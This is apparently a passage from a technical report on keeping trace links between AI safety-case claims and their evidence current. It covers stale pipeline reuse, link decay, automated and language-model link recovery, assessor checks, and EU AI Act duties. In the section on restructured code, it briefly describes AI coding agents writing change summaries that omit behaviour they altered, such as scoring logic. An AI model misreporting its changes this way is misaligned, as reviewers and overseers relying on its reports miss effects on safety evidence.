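Stale evaluation results are the most serious form of this problem for a safety case, because its claims rest on them. They may occur partly because evaluation comes late in a pipeline, so a gap in any earlier step can make its results out of date. Stale reuse was less common among the narrower set of steps that had formally declared their output as metrics or plots, occurring in only 0.9% of commits.

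Commits that touched code led to stale reuse 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for commits that changed only the data DVC tracks. This difference doesn't show that developers declare their data more carefully than their code, because the reference list adds only code and configuration files. The replay could easily miss an evaluation step that read an undeclared test set.

### The Cook County property valuations

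One of the 714 pipelines belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which builds models that help determine the assessed value of every home in the county. Its estimates affect people's taxes. According to a copy of the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms, the county has over a million residential properties, and the model estimates what each would have sold for in the previous year.

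Each step of the pipeline runs an R script. Until August 2024, the `dvc.yaml` file declared the data and settings for each step but not the script, so if someone changed only a script, DVC would skip that step.

On 24 January 2024, a developer changed one line in the evaluation script, which calculates whether the office values similar homes consistently and whether it treats cheap and expensive homes alike. The old line capped every estimated value at 1 before these calculations. Taken literally, it would turn an estimate of $300,000 into $1. The new line changes only estimates below 1, which it raises to 1. DVC would have kept the fairness statistics from before the correction.

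The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the repair, and the evaluation step was stale in 50 cases. The developers made the repair in August 2024 by adding each script to its step's dependencies, and the replay found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits. This supports the analysis, because the developers had independently made the repair that follows from it.

The replay calculates what DVC would have done, but staff can run the scripts without DVC or force a step to rerun. The replay therefore does not show that the office ever relied on a stale statistic.

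### Rerunning a sample of reused steps

A team can look for missing dependencies without knowing what they are by using shadow re-execution. The team reruns some of the steps it would have skipped because no declared dependency had changed, then compares the new results with the stored ones. If the results differ, a dependency is probably undeclared.

Suppose the team reruns a random share ρ of its reused steps, and a missing dependency has made one result stale. The chance that the fault escapes notice through *n* releases is

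(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

If the clinic reran 10% of its reused steps at each release, a stale E1 would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going undetected through ten releases. The chance would fall below 5% only after 29 releases.

The formula assumes that a rerun always reveals the fault. In the audit, only 35% of stale reuses involved a change that plausibly altered the result. If each rerun had a 35% chance of revealing a difference, the clinic would need 85 releases instead of 29. This matters less than it seems because a missing dependency does no harm until it changes a result.

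Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated the method on the histories of the 714 pipelines. The table shows how much each approach reduced the number of commits with stale reuse when the team reran 10% of reused steps:

| Response to a difference | If every stale input changes the result | If 35% do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the one missing dependency | 22% | 12% |
| Start declaring all imported code | 55% | 41% |

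Patching one dependency at a time worked poorly because developers keep adding files, and each new file can create another gap. Finding an undeclared dependency is more useful as a warning that the whole list is unreliable. The team still has to wait for the first discovery, though, and only 46% of affected pipelines ever had one at this rate. Declaring imported code from the start reduced stale reuse by 87% without any shadow runs.

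For part of E1, the clinic could rescore the stored replies at every release instead of relying on a 10% sample, since rescoring takes little compute. This would immediately reveal a change to `miss_rules.json` that altered the count.

### What happened when they ran the steps

The audit relied on reading code to judge whether a change would alter a result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to check this by running the steps. They found 124 stale reuses that looked testable without a network connection, and sampled 40. For each one, they planned to run the step twice on the code before the commit and once on the code after it.

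| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The two earlier runs agreed, and the later result was different | 1 |
| The two earlier runs agreed, and the later result was the same | 2 |
| The step ran before the commit but failed after it | 1 |
| The two earlier runs gave different results | 4 |
| They could not install the required packages | 6 |
| A file was missing | 5 |
| A package was missing | 5 |
| The code had another error | 11 |
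| Other failures | 5 |

Only three cases gave a clean comparison, and the result differed in one of them, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave a company. Its first step reads the list of customer characteristics from a settings file that the developers had not declared as a dependency. When someone added 13 characteristics to the list, DVC would have kept the old data table without them.

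Three cases, with one change among them, are far too few to estimate a rate. The ten cases with a missing file or package also show incomplete declarations, because a step that declared everything it needed would have had those inputs.

Such failures are common in public code. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) found that only two of 19 notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) were fully reproducible, and that 11 failed because data files were missing. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025), which covers 42,546 notebooks, lists missing input files and missing packages as the top two reasons notebooks don't run.

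### How far the results apply to safety cases

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treat the output of each step as a stand-in for a piece of safety evidence. That is reasonable for studying how reuse goes wrong, but the 3.3% is not an estimate of how much safety evidence is stale. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. The rate was between 3.0% and 4.8% in every subset they tried, including larger and recently active projects, so a few unusual projects do not explain it. But a company that has to satisfy a regulator may declare its dependencies more carefully, or it may miss more of them because its pipelines are much larger.

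A release usually contains many commits, so a stale result has more chances to appear, but a later commit may also trigger the rerun that replaces it. The replay doesn't show which effect is stronger.

The reference list misses files whose names the program computes at run time, code it imports in unusual ways, and data stored outside the project. It also flags a step when someone changes an imported file, even if the step never uses the part that changed. This helps explain why so many of the audited changes were harmless.

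The failure mechanism generalizes much better than the failure rate, because the release gate works the same way whether a result describes house prices or missed emergencies. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran their own gate on the histories, it released all 1,237 commits in which the replay had found stale reuse, just as it had released their test scenario with an undeclared dependency.

Safety tests of language models are probably as exposed as the evaluation steps in the replay. This is an inference from the fact that they depend on prompts, generation settings and scoring rules, the kinds of input that developers in the audit had left out. Nobody has measured how often a stale result makes a safety claim false. A claim can still hold when a result is stale. For example, if the true count for E1 were 17 instead of 18, the record would be stale but G2 would still hold.

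## Why links decay and how they are kept current

A link that is complete and exact when someone records it can still mislead a reader a year later. It can fail in three ways, and a check that detects one may miss the others.

### Broken, overwritten and outdated links

Some links break because someone has moved or deleted the file. DVC, for example, keeps large datasets and models outside the code repository and leaves a small text file containing a digest in their place. Barrak, Eghan and Adams, in *On the Co-evolution of ML Pipelines and Source Code*, studied 391 public DVC projects and found no record of a shared storage location in 127. Most of the 127 had used DVC for only a day, and others may have kept the location private, but in either case an outsider has a digest and no file to compare it with.

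A failed download is the early sign of a broken link, but people often discover it only when an assessor asks for the file. The clinic should therefore have a program fetch every linked file once a week. Notices that a supplier will retire a model or that someone plans to move a server give earlier warning.

Other links still open, but the content they point to has changed since someone recorded the link. The early sign is a digest that no longer matches the content. If nobody recorded a digest, a modification date later than the test is a good reason to look more closely.

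The hardest failure to detect occurs when the link and the file are intact but the file no longer supports the same conclusion. Suppose a clinician rereads the test messages behind E1 and notices that 600 of the 3,000 still contain a receptionist's note, "URGENT, call back". New messages reach the assistant without such notes, so these 600 were far too easy. The assistant missed none of them, so all 18 misses came from the other 2,400, a rate of 0.75% with a 95% upper bound of about 1.1%. G2 no longer has the support it needs, although every digest still matches.

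The early signs of this failure come from outside the file. The assistant may miss more urgent messages in use than it did in the test, clinicians may disagree with the labels, other users of a public benchmark may report a fault, or one part of a test may give an unusually good result. No program can detect these signs from a digest, but the clinic can keep a short file of known problems for each test set and link E1 to that file as well. When the clinician adds a line about the receptionist's notes, the problem file's digest changes and E1 gets a flag.

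A change in the argument can have the same effect. If new medical guidance says that sudden hearing loss needs same-day attention, the meaning of "urgent" in G2 changes, and some labels in the old test set become wrong.

### Links that should stay as they are

Before choosing a way to keep links current, the clinic has to decide which links to update. E1's "measured on" links describe a past event, the test of 14 March on weights `9c41…`, so they will still be true in ten years. If a program redirected the link from those weights to the newest ones, the record would describe a test that nobody ran. The clinic maintains links like this by keeping the old files available.

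Links about the present do need updating. C1 must identify the configuration patients use today, A1 must link to the current registration rules, and G2 must link to the result that now supports it. Most research on link maintenance deals with such links, usually from a requirement to the code that currently implements it.

Even here, moving C1 to the new weights does not renew E1, which still describes the old ones.

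### What makes links decay

#### Developers restructure code

Developers often rename, split and move code, which leaves old links pointing to the wrong place or nowhere. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that developers often postpone updating links or never update them, so links in industrial projects are frequently missing or out of date.

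AI coding agents can make this worse. Banerjee and colleagues point out that agents can write a whole project from a plain-language description, but the code usually lacks links to its requirements. The agents' summaries of their changes can also be inaccurate. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to speed up the scoring script, and the agent also changes how the script counts empty replies. If its summary mentions only the speed, a reviewer who relies on it will have no reason to look at E1.

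#### Pipeline files and code change together

Changing a machine learning project's code often requires changing the pipeline file that describes how to run it. To see how often pipeline files change, Barrak and colleagues divided the history of each of the 199 projects with at least ten commits into ten equal parts. In nine of the ten parts, the typical project changed at least half of its DVC files.

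They then looked at ten projects that each had more than ten merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that developers propose and review together. In the median project, 27% of the pull requests that changed source code also changed a pipeline file, as did 51% of those that changed tests.

The results for single commits are very different. Only about 7% of commits that changed source code also changed a pipeline file, and for tests the median was zero. Developers apparently finish the work in several steps, and the code and the pipeline file can be inconsistent in between. A program that checks links after every commit will therefore flag mismatches that the next commit fixes. Checking when someone merges the pull request would avoid many of these flags.

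These figures count only the updates that developers made. If someone changed the code and forgot to update the pipeline file, the percentage goes down, even though such omissions make links go out of date, as the undeclared dependencies in the previous section showed. On the other hand, two files can change in the same pull request without either change requiring the other. The data is also from February 2020, when DVC was new and 59% of the projects had used it for less than a day.

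#### Copies on different platforms drift apart

Many developers keep a language model's training code on GitHub and publish its weights on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two platforms for 325 model families. Changes on GitHub took 16 days on average to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. In the most common pattern, which covered 39% of families, activity on the two platforms overlapped little, and developers often continued on one after they had become inactive on the other.

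Developers created a Hugging Face page for an Indonesian language model in June 2020 and did not update it until late September. In the meantime, they changed the base model in the GitHub code, corrected model names and added a training script. They then copied only a few of these changes to Hugging Face, so some of the information there was still out of date. Anyone who linked a claim to the weights on one platform and the code on the other could have paired mismatched versions.

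Ajibode and colleagues compared the timing of changes and did not follow each change from one platform to the other. They think the true gap is probably larger. Among other things, they advise recording which GitHub commit produced each set of weights, which would also let a reader match the two copies without using dates.

*An Exploratory Study of Dataset and Model Management* (Toma and Bezemer, 2024) found that most datasets and models in open-source machine learning applications were poorly integrated with version control. Developers rarely updated them in the repository, although both are likely to change during development. If a repository shows no recent change to a dataset, that is therefore weak evidence that the data is the same.

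*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 33% of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, a page describing a model's uses, performance and risks. A clinic that wants to cite a card for its base model may therefore find none. Half of the existing cards have fewer than about 240 words. The count covers a single moment, so it doesn't show how often developers revise the cards.

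#### Discarded experiments, separate tools and harmless alerts

The evidence for three other causes is thinner, though all of them are plausible.

Machine learning teams try many ideas and abandon most of them. Barrak and colleagues closely examined 25 active projects and found that five had pipelines that repeatedly grew and shrank as developers added and removed files or steps. Another project deleted 20 of its 85 steps in two sets of changes. A link to something left over from a failed experiment is worse than a broken link to a deleted step, because it still opens and the mistake is harder to notice. If the clinic trained 30 trial versions of its assistant and kept them all in one folder, an engineer could easily link C1 to the wrong one.

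Safety analysts and developers also tend to work in different tools. An engineer who uses a code editor to change the cut-off for "urgent" may never open the program that holds the safety argument. The closest evidence again comes from Ajibode and colleagues, who found that changes on GitHub and Hugging Face were more alike when some people contributed to both. This is only a correlation, and the model's age and the amount of collaboration also seem to matter.

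Finally, people may learn to ignore flags if false alarms are frequent. *Empirical Analysis on CI/CD Pipeline Evolution in Machine Learning Projects* (2024) reports that developers often made unnecessary changes to the files that configure automated building, testing and release, because of bad practices such as listing software dependencies directly in them. If a safety case links to such a file, each of these changes raises a false alarm. The study did not examine how people respond to flags, but staff who clear forty false alarms a month could easily start dismissing flags by reflex, as train drivers cancel a warning buzzer in Kelly and McDermid's example.

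### Changes in working practice

The clinic can deal with several of these causes by changing how it works:

| Cause | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|
| Code and pipeline files change in separate commits | Check the links when someone merges a pull request |
| Copies drift apart | Store the commit of the training code with every set of weights |
| Discarded experiments | Link the safety case only to versions that a named person has accepted, and stop anyone from deleting a linked file |
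| Separate tools | Show developers the affected argument nodes in the pull request, and ask for the reason for the change |
| Harmless alerts | Link to single settings, combine the flags from one pull request, and count how many flags lead to any action |

Suspect flags catch every change in content if the links have digests, but they can't reveal a missing link or an unrecorded flaw in a benchmark. Someone also has to decide what to do about each flag.

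Asking developers for their reasons, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang proposed, makes that decision easier. With only the flag, the reviewer would know just that E1 needs a rerun. If an engineer also writes "lowered the cut-off because nurses reported missed chest pain", the reviewer learns that E1's test set may contain too few messages about chest pain.

### Updating links automatically when code moves

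For restructured code, researchers have built programs that update the links themselves.

In one approach, a program monitors edits to a design diagram and matches them against rules that describe common sequences of actions. If someone creates a new component, moves half of an old component's contents into it and renames both, the program can recognise a split and copy the old component's links to the new one. When no rule fits, it prompts the person to update the links. Automatic updates work only while people edit in a tool that the program can monitor, and only for changes that someone has described in a rule.

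The Trace Link Evolver updates links after the code has changed. It compares the old and new versions, looks for known kinds of restructuring, such as a renamed or split class, and combines these with text matching to decide where each link should now point. If an engineer at the clinic split `score.py` into two files, a similar program could extend the original file's links to both. In a test on 27 releases of the Cassandra database, the updated links were significantly more accurate than links rebuilt from text matching alone.

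*Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification* (Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc, 2018) describes a program trained on a project's existing links. For each pair of items, the program calculates 131 features, most of which measure how well the two texts match or how easy they are to match with anything. It then classifies the pair as linked or not, and can do so again whenever either item changes. On 11 datasets from six software systems, it had higher precision and recall than seven text-matching methods. It would probably also learn any mistakes in the existing links, so it suits a project whose links were good until recently.

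Many teams describe each requirement in a numbered "issue" and put that number in the commit message. ILCom records which files a developer opens and edits before each commit, then links those files to the issue cited in the message. It removes links that look accidental, for example because the developer only glanced at the file, and uses references between files to add some missing ones.

In a test with student developers, 90% of ILCom's links were correct, and it found 79% of the true links. With only the issue numbers and the files in each commit, those figures were 68% and 44%. An earlier version asked developers to select the requirement before they started work, but they often forgot, and only 43% of its links were correct. This suggests that a method works better if it relies on something developers already do.

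ILCom also depends on commits including issue numbers. In a set of seven open-source projects, only about 60% of commits had one. The clinic could require an issue number in every commit and use the same convention for argument nodes, so that a commit meant to reduce missed messages would mention G2.

### Recovering lost links with language models

If nobody has kept the links, a team can try to recover them from the text of the requirements and the code. Few of the possible pairs of a requirement and a code file are true links. In eTour, a tourism system that is one of the datasets Banerjee and colleagues used, 58 requirements and 116 code files make 6,728 pairs, and only 308 of them are true links.

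Until recently, most methods based on language models first searched for the files whose wording was closest to the requirement, then asked the model about each one. If the search misses a file, the second step cannot recover it. In eTour, six files together implement the requirement that a tourist can leave feedback about a site. Existing methods found the two files with similar wording and missed the other four. In Dronology, the drone system from the earlier study of safety artifact trees, a search for the 20 closest files to each requirement found only 176 of the 393 true links.

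Banerjee and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 all the code at once and told it to prefer a wrong link to a missed one. They also tried a debate, in which one copy of the model argues that certain files belong to the requirement, another argues that they don't, each answers the other, and a third copy decides. These are the averages over three Java systems, with the ILCom test for comparison:

| Method | Test | Precision | Recall |
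|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Student project | 37% | 56% |
| Issue numbers in commits | Student project | 68% | 44% |
| ILCom | Student project | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5 on the 20 closest files | Three Java systems | 44% | 42% |
| GPT-5 on all the code | Three Java systems | 18% | 81% |
| GPT-5 debate | Three Java systems | 25% | 71% |

The two tests used different projects, so small differences between their results mean little. But recording what developers did gave far fewer wrong links than asking a language model to work out the links afterwards.

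The whole-code method is still useful when a person checks every proposed link. On eTour it proposed 1,141 links, of which 269 were correct, and missed 39 correct ones. A reviewer would have to read only 17% of all possible pairs. The debate cut the list to 797 links but missed 51 correct ones. On Dronology, however, the debate missed 195 of the 393 correct links, so its average recall does not reliably predict its recall on a particular project.

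With one link in five missing, the recovered set can't be treated as complete in a safety case. The clinic could use the method to look for gaps in its existing links by checking each link that the model proposes but the records lack. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. But the three datasets have been public for years, so GPT-5 may have been trained on parts of them, which would make its results better than they would be on private code.

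Other recent studies test language models on ordinary software projects. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) covers links from documentation to code, *Establishing Traceability Links between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (2025) covers links from release notes to the changes they describe, and *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) covers links from the goals of the Rust programming language project to online discussions. None of these studies covers links from safety claims to datasets, model weights or test runs.

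The results may carry over to the clinic's scripts and configuration files, which contain words that a model can compare with a claim. They are unlikely to carry over to the weights, because a file of 8 billion numbers contains nothing that resembles "fewer than 1% of urgent messages". Reading the file also won't show which version a test used in March, so the pipeline has to record that link when the test runs.

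*ReqToCode* (2026) makes the related criticism that all recovery methods work in retrospect. It proposes putting references to requirements in the code, so that the link exists from the start.

### Predicting links inside a safety argument

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tests whether a program can predict the links between the nodes of an assurance case. It uses graph neural networks, which take into account each node's text and the nodes connected to it, and reports a ROC-AUC of about 0.76.

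ROC-AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random pair of nodes that has a link than to a random pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four main models in the test ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 and averaged 0.76, which means ranking the linked pair higher about three times in four.

A ROC-AUC of 0.76 is good enough to suggest where a person should look first, but far too weak for a program to add or remove links by itself. The human-written test cases had about 24 nodes and 23 links each. With 24 nodes there are 552 possible links, counting both directions, so 529 of them are wrong. A program with this score might find 70% of the true links while wrongly accepting 30% of the others. It would propose about 16 true links and 159 false ones, so fewer than one proposal in ten would be correct. This problem did not arise in the published test because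 it used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

The test also included only 11 human-written cases, because few are public. Small language models that read only the text scored between 0.51 and 0.59, hardly better than guessing. These models had at most 8 billion weights, so their scores are weak evidence about how the best current models would do. When Ikhwantri and Marijan removed the graph part of their best model, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.68. The graph models therefore rely heavily on the surrounding links, and would probably do worse on an argument in which many of those links were already missing.

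Training on cases written by a language model worked badly. One graph model's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.64 when it was trained only on cases written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o reproduced most of the elements in the human-written arguments but connected them differently. A team that drafts its safety case with a language model should therefore check the links between elements at least as carefully as the text.

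All of this concerns links within the argument, such as the arrow from G1 to G2, and doesn't show whether a program could tell that E1 should link to a particular set of weights. The clinic's argument has only nine nodes, so a person can check its arrows in a few minutes.

### Does upkeep cost more than it returns?

Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, write that people often see the cost of creating and maintaining traceability links as excessive and avoid it unless regulations require the links. Even in regulated industries, teams often add the links late, to satisfy a certifier, and some are incomplete, wrong or contradictory. Such links cost money and help nobody, so developers who have worked only with them have good reason to doubt the benefits of traceability.

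The best evidence that trace links help developers comes from a controlled experiment. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing Java programs. Each person did half the tasks with trace links and half without, sketching solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced about 50% more correct solutions.

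A summary from the software company itemis, *benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, reports that the participants worked on 461 tasks. The tasks were bug reports from GanttProject, a project-planning program, and a change to the requirements of iTrust, a medical records system. The average time fell from 889 seconds to 678, and the share of correct solutions rose from 50% to 74%.

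The gain in correct solutions probably matters more for safety than the three and a half minutes saved, because an engineer who misunderstands what a change affects may leave a false claim in place.

However, Mäder and Egyed gave participants ready-made links, so their results don't include the work of creating or maintaining them. If upkeep took an engineer at the clinic two hours a month, the links would have to be used for about 34 tasks of this kind each month to save that much time. The clinic may not have that many, and the links would then have to be justified by the mistakes they prevent.

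The experiment also provides little evidence about AI projects. The tasks were short and involved finding the right place in ordinary code. Nobody had to decide whether a test result still applied to a retrained model, or trace a claim back to a dataset. The benefit could be larger in AI projects, because an engineer can't tell from a model's weights which data produced them. It could also be smaller, because almost any retraining means running the same tests again, regardless of the links.

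The experiment also did not compare accurate links with stale ones. One participant said that the links had put "my focus on the relevant parts of the code". A stale link would direct attention just as effectively to the wrong part, and an engineer who trusted it might do worse than one who searched the code without links.

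## Checking whether a set of links can be relied on

A link to the wrong file can do more harm than no link, so an assessor should test a set of links before relying on it. Someone other than the person who made the links should carry out the four steps below, because people tend to overlook the same things twice.

### Step 1: Look for gaps in both directions

The assessor starts from the argument and looks for nodes with no artifact. This requires a rule about which links each node should have. Taguchi, Daisuke and colleagues (2014), in *Linking Traceability with GSN*, present a meta-model, which describes how the elements of a safety case relate to those of a traceability model, and apply it to a case from a railway standard. An assessor can turn a model of this kind into coverage criteria. For the clinic, they could be:

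- every claim at the bottom of the argument has a "supported by" link
- every item of evidence has at least one "measured on" link and one "derived from" link
- every assumption has a "valid under" link
- every context node has a "configured by" link
- every artifact that can affect the assistant's behaviour or a test result leads to at least one node, directly or through its lineage

A program can check the first four. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a similar program for whole standards. It uses a guideline to determine which types of artifact should be linked, then searches a project's records for missing, redundant and inconsistent links.

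To check the last criterion, the assessor needs a list of artifacts from another source, because the link records alone can't show which artifacts are missing. The assessor can run the assistant and each test once, and log every file the software opens and every online service it calls. At the clinic, this log would include `convert_marks.py` and `miss_rules.json`, the two files missing from E1's record.

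Full coverage shows only that links exist. An engineer could meet every criterion by linking each node to one enormous folder.

### Step 2: Sample links and open them

The assessor next picks links at random from the complete list. The developer must not choose them, and they must not all come from one document, where one person may have made every link. For each link, the assessor does three things:

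1. Open the artifact at its recorded location.
2. Recompute its digest and compare it with the recorded one.
3. Read enough of it to judge whether it is what the node describes.

Reading the artifact catches links that were wrong from the start. If an engineer linked E1 to the result of a different test, the digest would still match.

Suppose a large project has 2,000 links and the assessor finds no fault in a sample of 40. If a share *p* of all the links is faulty, the chance of drawing 40 good ones is about

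(1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 0.072. At 95% confidence, the fault rate could therefore still be about 7%, which would mean some 140 faulty links. Larger samples give tighter limits:

| Links sampled | Faults found | Highest fault rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 149 | 0 | 2% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

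If one of 40 checked links is faulty, more than a tenth of the rest could be faulty too, so the developer can't just repair that link. The assessor should find out how the fault arose and check every link made in the same way.

A program can recompute all 2,000 digests, but a person has to read the links, so the sample is mainly for the reading. The assessor should also read every link behind a claim with a narrow margin, such as G3, where one more failure would reverse the conclusion. The clinic's original table has only 24 links, so the assessor can read them all.

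### Step 3: Plant changes and see what the links flag

Sampling recorded links can't reveal missing ones. To look for those, the assessor changes things in a copy of the project and checks which of the affected nodes are flagged. A tracing tool's published results are a poor substitute for this test, because many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose designs or prototypes, while fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings.

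Before making each change, the assessor writes down which nodes it should affect. The results at the clinic might look like this, leaving out the claims further up the argument:

| Planted change | Nodes affected | Nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the tuned weights with an older version | E1, E2, C1 | E1, E2, C1 |
| Count a "same day" mark on an urgent message as a miss, in `miss_rules.json` | E1 | None |
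| Allow children to register as patients | A1 | A1 |
| Split the "medication" message type into two | E3 | E3 |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a comment in E1's scoring script | None | E1 |

The links caught five of the six affected nodes and raised one false alarm, so recall and precision are both 83%.

The choice of changes can easily make the links look more reliable than they are. Without the change to `miss_rules.json`, recall would have been 100%. The assessor should therefore change some of the artifacts that had no links in step 1. The test should also include at least one event that alters no project file, such as a batch of Spanish messages, which should raise a flag on A1.

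Real past changes are less open to this bias. The seminar report by Cleland-Huang and colleagues includes a test of ImpRec, a tool that suggests which documents an engineer may have to revise after a problem report. Markus Borg and colleagues ran it on 12 years of reports from an automation company, and its top ten suggestions contained about 40% of the affected items. An assessor could replay the clinic's last 20 changes in the same way, but the clinic's records include only the effects that someone noticed at the time.

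### Step 4: Reproduce one result from its record

Finally, the assessor should choose a test result, preferably one with little margin. Someone who did not run the original test then tries to reproduce that result from the evidence record alone, on a clean computer and without help from the team.

For E1, running the scoring script again on the stored outputs should give exactly 18 misses. Running the model again with the recorded weights on the 3,000 messages may give a slightly different number, so the clinic has to know how much the count normally varies. If five earlier runs gave between 16 and 20 misses, 19 would not be a concern, but 30 would.

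At the clinic, the scoring would fail immediately, because E1's record leaves out `convert_marks.py`. On a computer with an old copy of that file, the script might run normally and nobody would notice the omission.

Only three of the 40 attempts to rerun steps from public pipelines gave a clean comparison, so assessors should expect failures here. E2 is harder to reproduce than E1 because the supplier may have retired the judge model. A success is good evidence about other records that the same program wrote, but little evidence about records that someone typed by hand.

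### Which failures should stop a release

A failure should stop a release if it means that a claim could be false without anyone knowing.

| Failure | What it reveals | Stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| A node lacks a link that it needs | Nobody can check what the node relies on | Yes |
| An artifact that affects behaviour leads to no node | Changes to it go unnoticed | Yes, until the clinic links it and repeats the tests it affects |
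| A linked artifact is missing | Nobody can inspect the evidence | Yes, if the claim has no other support |
| A digest doesn't match | The file is not the one the author relied on | Yes, until the clinic restores the file or repeats the test |
| C1 and the evidence identify different versions | The clinic tested a different system from the one it will release | Yes, unless the difference is known to be harmless |
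| A planted change raises too few flags | A link is missing, or the program doesn't follow it | Yes |
| A planted change raises too many flags | The links are too coarse | No, but staff may start to ignore flags |
| Rescoring gives a different count | The record omits an input, or the original count was wrong | Yes |
| A repeat run differs by more than the normal variation | The record omits something that affects the assistant | Yes |
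| The old software no longer runs, but rescoring gives the same count | Nobody can repeat the full test | No, if the release has a newer test of its own |

### What the engineering standards ask for

How far an assessor can accept a project's compliance with a standard in place of further checks depends on what the standard covers.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues explain that the aviation software standard DO-178B requires links from requirements to design, source code and the finished program, depending on how critical the requirement is. Its replacement, DO-178C, also calls for links that engineers can follow in both directions between requirements, code and tests. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, calls for similar links from each safety requirement to its origin, the design that meets it and the tests that verify it. The clinic could apply these rules to its output filter, which is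 ordinary software. The rules fit the tuned weights badly because nobody can write low-level requirements for the weights.

UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to keep the safety case up to date throughout the product's life and to monitor measurements that would show when a claim has stopped being true. This would help the clinic with A1, which can become false without any change to the software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and adds requirements for datasets and the argument that the AI component is safe enough.

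None of these standards sets a pass mark for the links, such as the share of planted changes that must raise a flag. Compliance with them is therefore better evidence for step 1 than for steps 3 and 4.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act's documentation and logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Aviation and machinery are handled separately, through sector laws that will take up the Act's requirements.

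One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding duties (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, the one on quality management.

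Suppose the clinic's assistant counted as high-risk and the clinic as its provider. The European Commission's *Article 11* says that a provider must draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, include:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- the provenance of the training data
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
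- relevant changes to the system throughout its life

These items would give an assessor much of the material for the four-step check. But the clinic could probably comply with a signed report recording that "version 7" missed 18 of 3,000 messages, because Annex IV doesn't require a digest of the weights or a link from the report to the claim it supports.

The Act uses the word "traceability" mainly about systems in operation. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the legal text, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A clinic log that recorded the language of each message would show that A1 was false, but no log of patients' messages can connect G2 to the test of 14 March. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*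 notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. It suggests giving every dataset a unique identifier and using a unique run identifier to reconstruct how a model was made, which would make the logs more like an evidence record.

Providers must also keep their documentation for ten years, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* sets out. The supplier of the clinic's judge model will probably retire it long before then, and nobody will be able to repeat the test, even with complete documentation. The amended Act, available on EUR-Lex, requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The clinic could use it to ask for exact version names and notice of every update.

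Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Without good version records, a provider that relies on this exemption can't easily show that the design hasn't changed significantly.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The supplier of the clinic's base model has separate duties, which already apply. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission starts enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, but suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

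Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and, as quoted by LexBlog, "protected from unintended alterations". Digests would be a simple way to detect such alterations.

The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, which requires a full risk assessment before a model's release and again under certain conditions. A company need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The company must decide which parts those are, just as the clinic must decide whether E1 still applies to a new release. Without links from each conclusion to the snapshot and tests behind it, the company would have to decide largely from memory.

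The chapter also requires a changelog with a version number and date, but for the company's risk management framework, not for each model. A company could therefore record every change to its framework and still be unable to say which model snapshot produced a given test result. METR (2025) outlines such a framework, which includes record keeping and scientific standards for evaluations, such as reproducibility. An assessor could test both by attempting step 4.

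### What happens when teams make links for the auditor

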